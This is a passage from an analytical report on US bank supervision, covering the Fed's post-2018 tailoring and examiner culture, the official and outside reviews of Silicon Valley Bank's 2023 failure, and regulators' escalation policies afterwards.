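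An examiner could still object to a bank's loans to heavily indebted companies and cite guidance as a description of good practice. But the examiner now had to show why the loans were dangerous at that bank, not just that the borrowers' debt exceeded six times their earnings. This is fairer to a bank with good reasons for its loans, but it takes longer and gives every bank more grounds to dispute an examiner's objections.

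### From public rejection to confidential rating

In March 2019 the Fed gave up its power to reject most firms' capital plans on qualitative grounds, a power it had used against Citigroup and others in 2014. The change applied even to the largest banks, though some firms new to the review could still be rejected on those grounds for a time. The Fed said firms had become better at planning and had much more capital. Examiners continued to assess how firms planned.

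By then the Fed could also record a poor assessment in the LFI rating, which it had adopted in November 2018. This rating replaced an older system that gave each holding company an overall score. Examiners now graded capital, liquidity, and governance and controls separately, with no overall score, on a scale from "broadly meets expectations" through "conditionally meets expectations" to two levels of "deficient". A firm with even one deficient grade lost its "well managed" status, a rule the Fed relaxed in the revision that took effect in January 2026.

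Under the LFI rating, a bank with plenty of capital could still lose the freedom to expand because of weak controls, so the rating was not lenient in itself. But ratings are confidential. Investors had learned from a public announcement that Citigroup failed the Fed's capital review in 2014, whereas they would not learn of a deficient rating. Managers would have less reason to fear a fall in the share price, and outsiders would have one fewer way to see what supervisors thought of a bank.

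### How examiners changed

Quarles thought these changes mattered less than how examiners behaved. In 2018 he said that changing the Fed's supervisory culture would be "the least visible thing I do" and the most consequential. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, who blame him for the bank failures of 2023, quoted the remark in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

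Quarles gave his fullest account of the programme in a January 2020 speech to banking lawyers on transparency, accountability and fairness. He argued that supervision needs its own safeguards because agencies write regulations in public but supervise in private, with a great deal of discretion. He wanted the Fed to invite comment on important guidance and send it to Congress. He also proposed limiting MRAs to violations of law and material safety and soundness problems, and bringing back the observations that the Fed had abolished in 2013. The Fed restored observations in 2025, four years after he left. In his last speech as a governor, in December 2021, he still argued that openness would make the Fed a more effective supervisor (Reg Report, *Quarles outlines ‘unfinished business’ for Fed as he bids so long*, 2021).

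Examiners seem to have changed their habits without formal instructions. In interviews for the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, staff repeatedly mentioned pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to meet a higher burden of proof, and to show that they had given banks due process. No written policy required this. Staff learned these expectations from internal discussions and from the behaviour they observed. They collected more evidence before issuing a finding or seeking an enforcement action, which caused delays, and sometimes they did not act at all. In 2021, for example, they told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

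Financial Advisor's *Fed Bosses Steered Examiners Away From Probing Problems Like SVB* gave a similar account, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people familiar with Fed supervision. It reported that the unwritten rules had shifted, particularly for small and mid-sized banks that officials did not think could endanger the whole system.

This evidence has weaknesses. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review, had succeeded Quarles and favoured stronger supervision. The staff were explaining a failure in their own supervision, so they had a reason to blame instructions from above. Smith, Masters and colleagues reported Quarles's reply that the review offered no evidence that changed expectations had impeded the supervision of the bank. Still, the staff described much the same change that Quarles had said he wanted to make, so it probably happened. Nobody has shown how far it went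 at other banks, or how many findings examiners would have issued without it.

In July 2018 the Fed raised the size at which a bank moved into its more intensive supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, to match the Act. Congress had changed which rules applied to these banks, but the Fed decided how closely to supervise them. A bank in the programme could have many more supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank had about 8 before it entered in 2021, and its new team grew to 20.

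For banks with between $10 billion and $100 billion in assets, the Fed set the depth and frequency of examinations partly through a programme called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk. According to the same review's chapter on the Federal Reserve's supervision, the programme used data to reduce staffing and burden at banks that looked safe and to concentrate on those that did not. Supervisory resources were also tight. Between 2016 and 2022, banking-sector assets grew by 37%, before adjusting for inflation, while supervision staff across the Federal Reserve System fell by 3%.

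### Fairness and cost against early warning

The due process argument is strongest for confidential findings. A bank that thinks an MRA is mistaken cannot say so in public, and it may not want to argue with examiners who will return next year to rate its management. Asking examiners for better evidence gives the bank some protection. It may also improve the findings, if examiners drop those they cannot support.

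Quarles argued that the character of regulation should match the character of the firm. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, quotes him and agrees that mid-sized banks are not complex enough to need the same treatment as the largest banks. Each stress test also costs money, and a mid-sized bank has less revenue to pay for it. Some commenters on the 2019 rules thought that any stress testing of Category IV banks cost more than it was worth. The Fed had concluded that the mid-year test, which it abolished for every bank holding company, gave managers and investors little information that the annual test did not.

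Others thought examiners had been looking at the wrong things. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness said that Fed supervisors had come to act like management consultants and had lost sight of the basic risks that make banks fail. On this view, tougher supervision of the old kind would mostly have produced more paperwork.

Some opponents of tailoring told the Fed that a bank tested every other year could take on more risk in the years between. Others wanted to keep the mid-year test until it had been through a full business cycle, which was reasonable, since the tests had so far run only during an expansion. Opponents also objected to easing liquidity standards for Category IV banks. The Fed replied that these banks generally had more stable funding and were less likely to lose it, even under stress.

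The Fed also noted that it would still collect monthly liquidity data from these banks, examine their capital planning in the years without a test, and order extra tests if a bank's risks called for them. That is a good answer if examiners use the data and act on what they find. But examiners were learning in those years to wait for more proof, so the Fed was relying more on their judgement while they were becoming less willing to use it.

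## Did lighter supervision cause the failure of Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw most of its deposits in two days. The Fed supervised both the bank and its holding company. SVB had quadrupled in size over the five years in which Fed examiners say they were learning to wait for more proof. The official reviews of 2023 blame the bank's managers first. It is harder to explain why supervisors let those managers carry on, and to judge how much the Fed's lighter approach under Randal Quarles contributed to that.

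### How the bank grew and failed

Start-ups often kept the cash they raised from investors at SVB until they needed it, so the bank's deposits grew very fast during the technology boom. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) records an increase from $103.2 billion in 2020 to $191.4 billion in 2021. At the end of 2022, about 94% of deposits were uninsured, meaning that they exceeded the amount the FDIC guarantees, usually $250,000 per depositor. Customers with uninsured deposits have good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

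SVB put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, and its holdings of securities rose from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. Interest rates were very low at the time, and existing bonds lose value when rates rise. The bank classed most of the bonds as "held to maturity", so it did not have to deduct a fall in their price from its profits or capital. In 2022 it also removed its hedges, contracts that would have protected it against rising rates, because it expected rates to come back down. Instead, rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. By then the held-to-maturity bonds had lost about $15.2 billion in value, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity of $15.5 billion.

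The table combines dates from the inspector general's review and the Federal Reserve's own review of April 2023. The ratings are CAMELS scores, where 1 is the best.

| Date | At the bank | Among supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $50 billion in assets | The bank is in the Fed's programme for regional banks, with a rating of 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
| July 2018 | Growth continues | The Fed raises the entry point of its large-bank programme from $50 billion to $100 billion |
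| February 2021 | Assets pass $100 billion | The bank enters the large-bank programme |
| May 2021 | Assets and deposits still growing fast | Examiners repeat the ratings of 2 overall and 1 for liquidity, using work begun the previous November |
| November 2021 | Assets near $200 billion | Examiners issue six findings on liquidity but postpone a downgrade |
| March 2022 | Deposits pass $200 billion; interest rates start to rise | An examination of governance begins |
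| May 2022 | The bank is removing its hedges | Examiners issue three MRIAs, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | The bank begins to fail its own liquidity stress tests | Supervisors present lower ratings to the board |
| August 2022 | Deposits are falling | First formal downgrade: 3 overall and for management, 2 for liquidity |
| November 2022 | The bank now expects its interest income to fall | Examiners issue an MRA on its interest-rate models |
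| February 2023 | Deposits still falling | Staff name the bank in a briefing to the Fed's governors |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities sales and a plan to raise capital | |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw $42 billion | |
| 10 March 2023 | Customers ask for another $100 billion | California's regulator closes the bank, with 31 findings open |

In those last two days, customers withdrew or asked to withdraw about 85% of all SVB's deposits. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, customers took out $19 billion over 16 days. By May 2023 the FDIC expected SVB's failure to cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

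### What Barr's review concluded

Three days after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) announced that Michael Barr, its Vice Chair for Supervision, would lead a review and publish it by 1 May. Fed staff finished on 28 April. They interviewed the supervisors and could read the confidential ratings and letters, many of which the Fed then released.

Barr favoured stronger supervision and also had a personal interest in the result, since he had run supervision since 2022 and part of the failure happened during his tenure. According to Kitco's *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors* (2023), Barr first heard about the bank's interest-rate risk at the February 2023 briefing.

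The Federal Reserve's review gives four causes for the failure. The bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not see how vulnerable the bank was. When they did see problems, they did not make the bank fix them fast enough. Tailoring and a less assertive style of supervision lowered standards and slowed supervisors down.

Much of the evidence for this last cause comes from the staff interviews, including the accounts of pressure to reduce burden and collect more proof. Interviewees also described two episodes at SVB. As the bank grew towards $100 billion, supervisors did not prepare it for the stricter standards ahead, because policymakers and senior officials in Washington worried that examiners would "pull forward" those standards to a bank that did not yet have to meet them. In late 2021, the new team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but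 officials in Washington and San Francisco decided that the team did not have enough support, since the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. Interviewees broadly attributed the delay in changing the rating to a heavier burden of proof on supervisors, years of talk about due process, and reluctance to overturn a recent rating.

The Fed's staffing records support part of this account. Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank more than doubled in size. Some of the drop in 2020 came about because the Fed paused examinations during the pandemic, but hours were falling before that.

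Barr's team wrote that it was difficult to judge how the changes in policy had affected SVB, and that a single failure offers little basis for dividing up the blame. The blog bankregblog called the conclusions about a weaker supervisory culture the most interesting in the review and also "the most nebulous". That seems right, since those conclusions rest largely on interviews.

The American Action Forum objected that the review should have blamed inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases, not the 2018 reform. The rate increases did cause the bond losses, but every bank faced them, and supervisors are supposed to check whether a bank can survive such increases.

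### What the inspector general added

The law requires an inspector general to investigate whenever a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. In September 2023, the Fed's inspector general published this review, which covered supervision from January 2018 until the failure. The office is part of the Fed, but it had not written the tailoring rules or supervised the bank, so it had less at stake than Barr or Bowman.

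Its three findings concern how supervisors worked. The regional team did not change its approach as the bank grew. The handover to the large-bank team went badly. Examiners should have examined much more closely how rising interest rates were affecting the bank's bonds.

The first two findings partly support Barr. The Federal Reserve OIG lists the 2018 Act and the Fed's tailoring rule among the reasons the regional team's approach did not change, and it says concern about applying large-bank standards too early contributed to the poor handover. But it also lists too few examiners, too little experience with large and complex banks, and the pandemic pause in examinations, and a stricter vice chair would not have fixed all of these.

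The third finding was that the large-bank team did examine SVB intensively but tended to concentrate on risk management and the processes around it. The team did not pay enough attention to the losses building up on the held-to-maturity bonds, even though the Fed's own surveillance staff had been writing about the danger of rising rates. The inspector general recommended guidance requiring a balance between forward-looking risks and plain financial indicators, and the Fed agreed. Three years later, Bowman made the same criticism the centre of her own account.

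GAO also reviewed the case and, in a March 2024 report, criticized the Fed's unclear procedures for escalation. This finding fits the inspector general's account better than an explanation based on deregulation alone.

### The Starling review

Michelle Bowman asked for an outside review in June 2023, when she was a Fed governor. After she became Vice Chair for Supervision, the Fed hired Starling Trust Sciences, a consulting firm, to do one. In *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Fed explains that its staff had done the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope, and that distance would now allow a more objective one. It adds that the new effort "is not about assigning blame."

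According to the first results, which Bowman (2026) announced on 18 September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses as early as March 2022, a year before it failed, and did not act on them. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* summarises the diagnosis as a "culture of risk aversion" and decision-making spread among too many people. Starling did not think deregulation or social media had contributed to the failure.

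In an October speech, Bowman said long-standing uncertainty about who could make decisions had delayed enforcement. She called some of the earlier conclusions unreliable. She also said two international bodies, the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, had copied language from other reports almost word for word without checking it (EconoTimes, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, 2026).

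The full review is unfinished. Starling published a second interim report on 30 November 2026. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 describes it as the second of four, with the last planned for early 2027 and policy recommendations to follow (*美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源*, 2026). The September report assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026). So when Starling first found that tailoring was not to blame, it was largely reinterpreting the existing record. The November report adds interviews with current and former Fed officials.

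Those interviews changed Starling's emphasis somewhat. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Starling now says supervisors took substantial action but left the bank's weaknesses in place. Starling blames divided authority between the Board of Governors in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. Of the four people who have led supervision at the Fed, with or without the title of vice chair, three described the vice chair's authority as executive and one called it "federated", apparently meaning shared. 中财网 adds that Starling found the Fed's operational problems to be persistent and not confined to particular officials or policy positions.

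### Warren's objections

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thinks the review is an attempt to excuse the people who loosened the rules. In a letter of 3 June 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that Bowman had voted for the 2019 tailoring rules and listed Quarles's links to Starling. He chaired the firm's April 2026 report on bank supervision and wrote its opening letter, and had earlier spoken to the firm in an interview and appeared at one of its events. The report described the weaknesses behind the 2023 bank failures as problems of governance and culture before they were problems of balance sheets. The senators asked whether Quarles had any role in the SVB review and whether Starling hoped to sell software to the Fed. They wanted Bowman to end the contract.

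In July Warren asked the Fed's inspector general to investigate. In her second letter, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she called a further review of the same failure potentially wasteful and cited Politico's reporting on the firm's difficulties. The Fed had extended Starling's contract from 6 July to October. Starling then asked for an extension to January 2027, partly because its investigators had struggled to obtain documents and speak to former officials. It also wanted the Fed to help with its legal costs if Congress questioned the firm about the report. Warren said the Fed had not answered her questions about how it chose Starling.

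Bowman defends the review mainly by criticising the earlier ones. She has a fair point about Barr's, which staff wrote in less than seven weeks for the official in charge. The criticism fits the inspector general's review less well, because that office worked for months and was not responsible for the policy. Stephen Scott, who leads the Starling inquiry, promises "facts, not politics" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

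Warren has shown a serious appearance of a conflict of interest, but not that Starling's account of who knew what is wrong. Much of that account matches what Barr and the inspector general had already written. Starling differs from both on tailoring, the issue on which its client has the most at stake. Its conclusion on tailoring needs the most evidence but has had less than its other conclusions, at least until the final report appears.

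According to Bowman's testimony, Starling found that ineffective supervision did not result from what Congress required in 2018. That finding does not rule out the Fed's own decisions as a cause, and relaxing the standards for a bank of SVB's size was largely the Fed's choice. In *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, an opinion piece in American Banker, Appel (2026) argues that decisions by the Fed's own board made the conditions for the failure possible.

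### Would the old rules have caught it?

Barr's team compared SVB's balance sheet at the end of 2022 with the rules that would have applied without the 2018 and 2019 changes. Under the full liquidity coverage ratio, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and roughly 17% short in February 2023. The Federal Reserve says such a shortfall would have required the bank to act differently.

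A 9% shortfall is small next to a run on 85% of deposits, so SVB would still have run out of money on 10 March if it had merely filled the gap. The ratio would have been more useful as a warning, because the bank could not change the ratio's assumptions to get a better result.

From July 2022, SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own liquidity stress test, and it repeatedly failed. Managers arranged more borrowing capacity, but slowly and incompletely, and they switched to less cautious assumptions, which made the shortfall look smaller. Supervisors knew about the shortfall and accepted the bank's description of it as "operational", although it broke a binding Fed regulation and should have led to a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA). Supervisors therefore already had one warning under the lighter rules. They might have taken a shortfall in a standard ratio more seriously,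 but this episode gives little reason to be sure.

The old capital rules would have helped less. They required banks to count paper losses on bonds classed as "available for sale", which would have lowered SVB's regulatory capital by $1.9 billion. But most of SVB's paper losses were on held-to-maturity bonds, and the old rules didn't count those losses either.

The case that lighter stress testing caused the failure is weaker still. Because the rules gave growing banks a long transition, the Fed would not have tested SVB until 2024. An earlier test might have drawn attention to the bank, but the Fed's severe scenarios in those years assumed a deep recession with low interest rates, in which SVB's bonds would have held their value or gained. The old rules also required the bank to run its own tests, but these would probably have been reassuring, because SVB's models predicted that rising rates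 would increase its income. According to Kitco, Barr said the models showed the bank earning more when it was losing more.

Another problem with the comparison is that SVB might have avoided the old requirements by limiting its foreign exposure, or held different assets from the start to meet them. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* summary says only that higher requirements would probably have made SVB more resilient but "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

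The delay in intensive supervision probably mattered more than any single ratio. The Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank programme to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. The large-bank team arrived in 2021 and by November had issued six findings on SVB's liquidity, which the regional team had rated 1 that May. A similar team arriving in 2018 would have found a bank a quarter of the size that had not yet bought most of its bonds. But the new team was slow to examine interest-rate risk, and an earlier one might have been too.

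### What supervisors could already do

Supervisors could have acted without the old rules. SVB had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors noticed deficiencies in how the bank managed this risk, but at first they raised them only in written advice or spoken remarks. They could have issued a matter requiring attention (MRA) telling the bank to get back within its limits by a fixed date. They issued the first MRA on interest-rate risk in November 2022, and it concerned the bank's models.

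Supervisors could also have lowered the ratings in late 2021 and moved faster after August 2022. A deficient rating normally leads to an informal enforcement action, in this case a memorandum of understanding. Several groups of officials in San Francisco, Washington and the state agency had to review the draft memorandum, and they considered waiting for the results of further examinations. After more than seven months of work, the Federal Reserve still had only a draft when the bank failed.

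The effect of any of these measures would have depended heavily on timing. SVB's paper losses on all its securities grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to about $17.7 billion a year later. The bank could have afforded an order to sell bonds or buy hedges in late 2021, but by late 2022 such an order might have ruined it, because selling would have turned the paper losses into real ones. Starling's date of March 2022 falls near the end of the period when the bank could still have fixed the problem at low cost. The downgrade that officials postponed in late 2021 would have come in time, but it concerned governance and might not have led the bank to change its bond holdings.

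### Were 31 findings too few, too weak or about the wrong things?

SVB had about three times as many open findings as similar banks, so examiners were not idle. The Fed's list of the 31 shows where their attention went:

| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside vendors | 15 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 |
| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 |
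| Money laundering and sanctions controls | 2 |
| Interest-rate models | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

According to EconoTimes, Bowman says that SVB received 54 findings from 2019 onwards, none of which required it to deal with its core financial risks. The list of findings largely supports her, since nearly half of the open ones concerned technology and vendors and only one dealt directly with interest rates.

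But the six liquidity findings were closely related to the main problem. One concerned how the bank grouped its deposits when estimating how quickly customers would leave, and another concerned its plan for raising cash in an emergency. If SVB had fixed both properly, its managers would have had a more realistic idea of how a run might go and might have been better prepared to borrow. The bank had 16 months to do so, but examiners did not press hard enough, and the findings were still open when it failed.

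Twelve of the 31 findings were matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs), but the bank's directors often treated supervisory findings as a compliance exercise. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. Managers' pay depended on short-term profits and did not include measures of risk. More findings of the same kind would probably not have changed this, but a limit on growth or a formal order might have.

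### Old caution or new caution?

Barr and Starling give similar accounts of supervisors who saw problems, gathered more evidence, looked for agreement and acted late. Barr's team attributes part of this to the policy change after 2017, while Starling considers the behaviour long-standing.

Earlier findings support Starling's account. In 2009, well before tailoring, David Beim found fear of speaking up and excessive deference at the New York Fed. Barr acknowledged in his review that many of its lessons resemble earlier ones, and he described the divided authority that Starling later emphasised. Reserve Banks formally decided ratings but in practice sought agreement from Board staff, who also graded the Reserve Banks' work. In 2022 those staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the SVB team's ability.

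Supervisors were already cautious before 2017, but the interviews, the fall in hours and the fear of applying standards too early all suggest that they became more so afterwards. The inspector general, who had less reason to blame Quarles, also found that tailoring played a part. The caution continued after Quarles left. Under Barr, supervisors spent months on a memorandum that they never delivered, which suggests that a new vice chair could not quickly undo what staff had learned, or that much of their caution had never depended on the vice chair.

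Lighter supervision probably contributed to the failure, mostly by delaying close attention until SVB was already very large. Most other banks under the same regime survived, so lighter supervision cannot explain why SVB in particular failed. Its uninsured deposits, its bonds and its managers' bet on falling rates explain that better.

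## How did supervisors respond to calls for more forceful action after 2023?

The FDIC had also seen trouble and acted late. It had been raising concerns with New York's Signature Bank since 2018, and the bank failed on 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). From then until the administration changed in January 2025, supervisors examined vulnerable banks more closely, issued more findings and lowered ratings. Most of this relied on internal instructions and examiners' judgement, which the next officials could change.

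### Barr's programme at the Fed

In his 2024 Columbia Law School speech, *Supervision with Speed, Force, and Agility*, Michael Barr explained what the Fed had changed in the year since SVB failed. He wanted supervisors to act while risks were still building, to use stronger tools when a bank did not respond, and to shift their attention quickly when conditions changed.

After SVB failed, the Fed changed how it supervised banks approaching $100 billion in assets. It had supervised banks below that size with methods designed for community banks, usually one examination a year plus others as needed. It began to assess the larger and more complex of these banks, including fast-growing ones, more often. As a bank neared $100 billion, the Fed's regional and large-bank teams were to coordinate and show the bank how firms just above the threshold managed their risks. Barr wanted the transition to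 be "more of a gradual slope and not a cliff". This nearly reversed the approach at SVB, where officials had worried about applying large-bank standards too soon, though the $100 billion threshold did not change.

Examiners also looked for banks that resembled SVB. They did extra examinations of banks with large unrealised losses, and continuously monitored a small number whose funding looked fragile. According to the Federal Reserve, in 2023 they required some banks with less than $100 billion in assets to hold more liquid assets, arrange better emergency funding, or reassess how quickly depositors might withdraw their money. They also looked more closely at banks with many commercial property loans, because demand for offices had fallen and interest rates had risen.

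In response to supervisors' habit of waiting for more proof, Barr said they had to be able to act on "imperfect information" while remaining fair and consistent. He did not say how much evidence would be enough. The strongest tool he discussed was making banks that managed risk badly hold extra capital or liquidity for a time. British and European supervisors already did this, and the OCC could raise an individual bank's minimum capital, but in February 2024 the Fed was still evaluating the idea.

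### Banks that do not fix their problems

The OCC concentrated on large or complex banks that had failed to fix their weaknesses for years. On 25 May 2023 it added an appendix on "persistent weaknesses" to its enforcement manual. Under the OCC's *PPM 5310-3* (2023), a bank may be considered to have persistent weaknesses if its composite or management rating has been 3 or worse for more than three years, if it has not promptly met every requirement of a formal enforcement action, or if it has had several enforcement actions within three years.

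The OCC then presumes that it should take further, increasingly severe action. It can limit the bank's growth, restrict its dividends, or make it hold more capital or liquidity. If the bank still does not improve, the OCC will consider making it shrink, sell businesses or leave some markets. In a statement from the OCC (2023), Michael Hsu, the acting comptroller, promised "growth restrictions and divestitures when warranted".

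The consultancy Treliant noted that Hsu had previewed this policy in January 2023, in remarks at Brookings about banks that are "too big to manage", so the bank failures that March did not prompt it. A similar policy at the Fed would probably not have helped with SVB, which had a rating of 3 for only seven months before it failed. A test that takes three years is too slow for a bank growing as fast as SVB was.

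The FDIC's new policy better addressed the failures. In 2018 the FDIC had recommended that Signature improve its liquidity stress tests and its emergency plan for raising cash. Several of these recommendations were still open when the bank failed, and the FDIC took enforcement action only the day before the failure. On 29 August 2023 the FDIC told examiners to consider enforcement action whenever a bank ended an examination cycle without correcting a matter requiring board attention, the FDIC's more serious kind of finding. Examiners who thought enforcement action unnecessary had to explain why in writing to regional managers. In its March 2024 report, GAO concluded that such an instruction would have made examiners consider escalating the concerns at Signature as early as 2019.

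But examiners could consider enforcement and decide against it. FDIC officials told GAO that they would go further and require escalation, yet in its November 2024 report GAO still described the instruction as being to "consider" enforcement. FDIC headquarters also could not easily check whether examiners were applying the policy to lesser findings, because it kept no central record of them. When GAO asked for the data, staff had to compile it by hand from examiners' spreadsheets.

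### Should some warnings trigger action automatically?

The Fed left more to judgement than the FDIC did. Its procedures listed ten factors for examiners to weigh before seeking enforcement, including the number and importance of open findings. They did not specify how many findings were too many or which ones were important. GAO recommended clearer, measurable criteria, and the Fed agreed.

Fed officials had defended the older approach, saying fixed criteria would leave examiners less room to respond to new kinds of risk. GAO answered that rules could set a minimum and examiners could still use their judgement beyond it. That answer is reasonable, but GAO's interviews suggest that vague wording was only part of the problem. Most of the SVB examiners it spoke to called the procedures clear and easy to apply, but they had still escalated too late.

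GAO also wanted Congress to change the law. Since 1991, supervisors have had to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls, a system known as prompt corrective action. But capital can fall very late in a bank's decline. At the end of 2022, SVB's parent company had a common equity ratio of 12%, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature had 10%. GAO suggested that the law should also require action in response to other warning signs, such as high interest-rate risk, heavy concentration in one kind of asset, or poor management. It had asked the agencies to consider such triggers in 2011, but they decided not to recommend them to Congress.

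FDIC officials told GAO that triggers would cost little to introduce and would help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023, but that the next crisis might have different causes. The Fed's objections, which GAO reported that November, concerned how banks and markets would react. A bank under stress is supposed to use its liquid assets, but it may hoard them if supervisors will punish it for dropping below a required ratio. If a fall in market prices triggered penalties, people trading with the bank could have a reason to push those prices down.

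In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress had already told the Fed to write a rule requiring early intervention at large bank holding companies, based on liquidity and other forward-looking measures as well as capital. The deadline was January 2012. The Fed proposed a rule that year but never finished it. Fed officials told GAO that other rules now served much of the same purpose and that returning to this one was not a priority.

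### More findings and lower ratings

In the Fed's report of late 2023, about half of large financial institutions had satisfactory ratings on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. American Banker noted that the share had stayed between 50% and 60% for several years but had fallen steadily since 2019, so the decline began while Randal Quarles was still in charge. By the end of 2023 the share was about one third, and the Fed reported a similar share for the first half of 2024.

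The Fed also publishes the number of findings that banks have not yet resolved:

| Firms | End of 2023 | Mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest US firms | 280 | 292 |
| Other US firms with $100 billion or more | 345 | 347 |
| Foreign banks with $100 billion or more in the US | 392 | 370 |
| US firms with $10 billion to $100 billion | 262 | 306 |
| US firms with less than $10 billion | 1,340 | 1,407 |

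Findings at the large firms rose in the second half of 2023, especially on liquidity and interest-rate risk, and then levelled off at just over 1,000. They kept rising at smaller banks, and fastest at those with between $10 billion and $100 billion in assets, which was SVB's group until 2021.

Barr said that the extra findings, downgrades and enforcement actions "do not represent a change in policy" and came from changes in the economy and interest rates. But in the same passage he also cited closer attention from supervisors. Both probably contributed, but the totals do not separate their effects.

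About two-thirds of the findings at large firms concerned governance and controls. Most of these firms met the Fed's expectations on capital and liquidity, so poor governance marks must explain many of the unsatisfactory ratings. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) say this was the common assumption at the time, and that about two-thirds of large domestic firms had therefore lost their "well managed" status and normally could not buy other companies.

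### Were examiners watching the wrong things?

Bankers and their lawyers had been complaining about the emphasis on governance since the spring of 2023. Jeremy Newell, who told Congress that supervisors had come to act like management consultants, had worked as a lawyer at the Fed and for banks. He was a fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, but testified in a personal capacity on 24 May 2023, the day before the OCC published its manual.

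Newell (2023) argued in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* that examiners were quite assertive with SVB, but about the wrong things. Even in their findings on liquidity, they mostly asked for project plans, better internal reviews and redesigned stress scenarios. SVB revised its procedures in response but did little to reduce the risk. In their only finding on interest rates, examiners gave the bank nearly eight months to correct its models. In Newell's view, perfect models would only have confirmed what SVB's public filings had disclosed for some time.

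Newell also doubted that stricter rules would have helped, because supervisors had not enforced the ones they had. SVB had no chief risk officer for seven months of 2022, in breach of a Fed rule. Supervisors decided not to cite the bank for this because it was looking for a replacement. Newell wanted the agencies to limit findings to risks that could threaten a bank's finances, and to have examiners form their own view of those risks. He also wanted them to abolish or overhaul the management part of the CAMELS rating. The FDIC moved in the opposite direction that same month, adding to its examination manual that assessing risk management and internal audit was "an equal, if not more important goal" than reviewing the business units that take the risks.

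Newell admitted that his conclusions were tentative. The Fed had published only the examination letters related to the causes of SVB's failure, so outsiders could not tell how much time examiners had spent on everything else. His example of the missing risk officer also weakens his distinction between process and risk, because having a chief risk officer is a governance requirement, and Newell thought that breaking it had probably made the bank less safe.

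Barr and Newell agreed on more than their supporters tended to suggest. Newell complained that supervisors had been too soft about SVB's bonds and deposits, and Barr wanted examiners to concentrate on important issues and match each finding to the severity of the problem. They disagreed mainly about what should prompt supervisors to act. Barr was willing to act on weak controls before a bank's finances got worse, while Newell wanted examiners to look first at the bank's exposure to losses and withdrawals.

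SVB's case supports Newell's argument. By 2022 anyone could see its uninsured deposits and the falling value of its bonds, and examiners did not need to study its committees to know it was in danger. Signature's case better supports Barr's argument. In its 2019 examination cycle, several years before the run, the FDIC lowered the bank's liquidity rating from 2 to 3 because of weak emergency planning and internal controls. But weak controls are very common. When two-thirds of large firms have a deficient rating, supervisors cannot tell from the rating alone which of them is likely to fail.

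### How much was binding by January 2025?

None of the main proposals had become a final regulation when the administration changed.

| Measure | Its form in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Closer supervision of growing and vulnerable banks (Fed) | Examiners' practice |
| Measurable criteria for escalation (Fed) | Agreed in principle, not written |
| Early intervention rule under Dodd-Frank (Fed) | Proposed in 2012, never finished |
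| Tougher action on persistent weaknesses (OCC) | Enforcement manual |
| Escalation of uncorrected findings (FDIC) | Memo to regional directors |
| Governance standards for larger banks (FDIC) | Proposed in October 2023, not final |
| Triggers other than capital (Congress) | Recommendation from GAO |

The OCC had gone furthest. It published its policy, so a bank could see what it risked by delaying fixes to its problems. It had also had enforceable guidelines on governance since 2014, and its examiners told GAO that these made escalation easier because examiners could rely on a regulation rather than guidance. Even so, the manual committed the OCC only to a presumption and to considering further action, and the OCC could rewrite it without asking for public comment.

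The Fed had no comparable guidelines, and under its 2021 rule it could not take enforcement action against a bank merely for departing from guidance. In November 2024 GAO recommended that the Fed decide whether to issue such guidelines. Fed officials had told GAO they were unnecessary, because examiners could address poor governance through MRAs and the law already let them act against unsafe or unsound practices. But MRAs depend on examiners' willingness to issue them, and new leaders can change that much faster than they can repeal a regulation. At the end of 2025, large firms had fewer than half as many open findings as a similar group had in mid-2024.

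The FDIC withdrew its governance proposal in 2025. That May, the Fed's chair cited the withdrawal when explaining to GAO why the Fed was still assessing its own options. Congress had not acted on the proposed triggers by February 2026. The Fed had agreed to clarify when examiners should escalate, but more than two years later, in August 2026, its staff told GAO that they were still evaluating the procedures.

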